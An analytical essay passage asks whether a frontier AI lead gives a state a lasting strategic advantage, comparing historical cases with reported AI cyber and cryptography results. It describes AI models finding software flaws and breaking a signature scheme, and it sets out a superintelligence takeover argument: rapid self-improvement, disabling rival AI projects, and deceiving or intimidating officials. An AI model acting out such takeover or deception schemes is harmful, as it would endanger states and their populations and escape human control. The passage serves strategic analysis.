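*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force has to reorganize to use it. Innovations that are cheap and need little reorganization spread quickly, and the first user soon loses its advantage. If an innovation is expensive and also requires new training, careers and tactics, few countries can follow.

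Aircraft carriers are his clearest case of a lasting advantage. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, but Japan and the United States worked out how to make carriers the center of a fleet. Japan used that skill at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, but lost four carriers at Midway six months later. American shipyards then built far more carriers than Japan could. The US Navy has kept its advantage because a rival needs decades of practice as well as the ships.

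Horowitz's theory suggests that a lead of a few months is hard to turn into a lasting advantage. Lasting advantage usually comes from reorganization, which takes years. If an armed force can use a tool at once, its rivals can often do the same as soon as they get it. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz argued that military AI would spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, and that first users would then struggle to keep an advantage. He expected specialized military systems to spread more slowly.

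By this reasoning, access to a frontier model matters less than what an army has built around it. This is close to the diffusion-centric view, so the third question overlaps with the second more than it first appears to. The main exception is software that can attack other software, because using it requires little reorganization.

### A hacking model with a head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave early access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, rather than releasing the model to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the company's prediction that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

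Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two versions before. Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced early access for about 150 more organizations.

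Among American companies, the lead was very short. On April 30, just over three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one attempt in ten could easily be luck. In a later AISI round, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. The newer version also completed a harder simulation that no model had solved before. Anthropic kept some of its lead, but it no longer had the only model that could do this kind of work. The simulated networks had no active defenses, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-guarded target.

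The lead over foreign models lasted somewhat longer, with a Chinese open-weight model taking about five months to show that it could build complete attacks by itself. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* had warned that such skills would not stay exclusive to Anthropic or the United States. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A company that improves its general model is therefore likely to make it better at hacking too.

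Mythos Preview comes close to meeting three of the conditions for a few months. It was briefly exclusive, its users needed only weeks to get results, and many of their targets had slow defenses. A government that had kept it secret and used it for attacks might have done considerable damage before its rivals had anything similar. It is much less certain that the damage would have lasted, because victims can repair systems and replace equipment, though they cannot recover stolen secrets. Defenders' gains last longer, because a flaw that Mozilla fixes in April is still fixed when a rival gets an equally good model in September. Each repair also reduces the value of an attacker's stock of unknown flaws.

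Epoch AI cites skeptics who point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but OpenAI also reserved its most permissive tools for vetted defenders, according to an article in Research & Development World. The same article quotes Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who estimated that organizations had three to five months before AI-built attacks became normal.

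### Secret knowledge about codes

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves that a website is genuine, is a clearer test case. If only one state knew how to break a widely used code, it could read its rivals' messages without their noticing.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method for confirming who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's codes, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.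 The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave the US government advance copies and published it on July 28. According to PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The lead produced exclusive knowledge in this case, but publication ended that advantage. The knowledge had no immediate use because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. If HAWK had become a standard while the flaw was still secret, the advantage would have grown with every system that adopted it.

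On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is the basis of the main new US standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent is a faster quantum attack on certain lattices with extra structure. Anthropic had given the results to outside cryptographers on November 16, and they published their review two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, which makes it useless in practice. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach. However, CIRG expects the new attack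 to improve. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, so defenders gained something too.

A third discovery is still secret. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and would not publish their methods. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

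This discovery is the closest a frontier lead has yet come to giving one government exclusive knowledge of strategic value. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. But the knowledge may not stay exclusive. Two companies separately found weaknesses, possibly the same ones, within months, so a third could too. Foreign researchers also know from the public warning that there is something to find. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

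The new standards also offer a countermeasure, since they rest on different mathematics. Martin reports that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses the newer codes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, but Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. In the formula, *C* is a few months for a technology company and several years for a slow ministry.

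The effects could also last, because a weakness might let a spy agency read messages it has already recorded, and changing the code later would not protect them. Nobody has said publicly whether these weaknesses allow that. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's cybersecurity agency expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security" rather than reach criminals, which suggests that states could use the weaknesses but does not show that any has. Even a very good source of intelligence is not a decisive strategic advantage. Britain and the United States read many German messages in the Second World War and still needed years of fighting to win.

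### The reply from superintelligence

People who hold the lead-centric framing can accept all of this and still argue that superintelligence would satisfy the four conditions together. It would stay exclusive because it would improve itself faster than rivals could copy it. Its owner could use it quickly by running millions of copies. Countermeasures would be weak because the defenders would be less intelligent than the attacker, and the effects would last because the owner could shut down rival AI projects before they succeeded. People who hold this view see little to learn from the atomic bomb because no earlier invention could design its own successor or plan its own use.

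They are right that past failures do not rule this out. But if no past case resembles superintelligence, history cannot support the prediction either, so the prediction must rest entirely on the argument about self-improvement.

Critics answer that the owner of the leading AI system would still need materials, factories and time to build something like a missile shield, and that a rival could see much of the work in satellite images. Similarly, the American advantage in carriers after Midway depended on shipyards as much as on skill.

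Secure nuclear forces are the hardest obstacle, because an attack on them has to succeed almost completely. Suppose a rival has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.95^8, or about 66 percent. The chance that at least one survives, with enough warheads to destroy many cities, is therefore about one in three. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance against each submarine, the chance that at least one survives is still about 8 percent.

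The lead-centric side can fairly object that each attack's chance of success would not be independent of the others, since a breakthrough that revealed one submarine might reveal them all. This is the most dangerous possibility. But a single mistaken assumption could also make every attack fail at once, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. Meanwhile, the rival would have reasons to disperse its weapons, put them on higher alert or sabotage the AI project, as the MAIM proposal expects.

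The leading country might avoid war by using its AI to bribe, deceive or intimidate the rival's officials. The rival's industry and submarines would protect it less against this. There is especially little evidence on this possibility, and Stalin's response to the American nuclear monopoly is a reason to doubt that a weaker power would give in.

### Which conditions have been met

| Case | Exclusive | Fast use | Weak countermeasures | Durable effects |
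|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear monopoly | Four years | No, few bombs until 1948 | No, the Soviet army threatened Europe | No dominance |
| US carrier fleets | Few serious rivals | No, built over decades | In part | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weeks at home, about five months abroad | Yes, for finding flaws | In part, because repairs were slow | Yes for repairs, untested for attacks |
| HAWK and lattice results | Weeks, until publication | No | No | No |
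| Undisclosed code weaknesses | So far, among allies | Not public | In part, because replacement is slow | Not public |

Some cases in the table show exclusive capability, fast use or durable effects, but in none were countermeasures more than partly weak, and no case is known to meet all four conditions. The carrier fleets brought a durable advantage only after a slow start, while Mythos Preview was quick to use but soon had competitors.

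It remains conjecture that AI could defeat a large nuclear arsenal, or that one country could keep a growing lead long enough to build the means to do so. A lasting gain in intelligence gathering is much more plausible, and the undisclosed weaknesses may already have provided one. That would justify trying to stay close to the frontier and replacing vulnerable codes quickly, even for a government that does not believe in a decisive strategic advantage.
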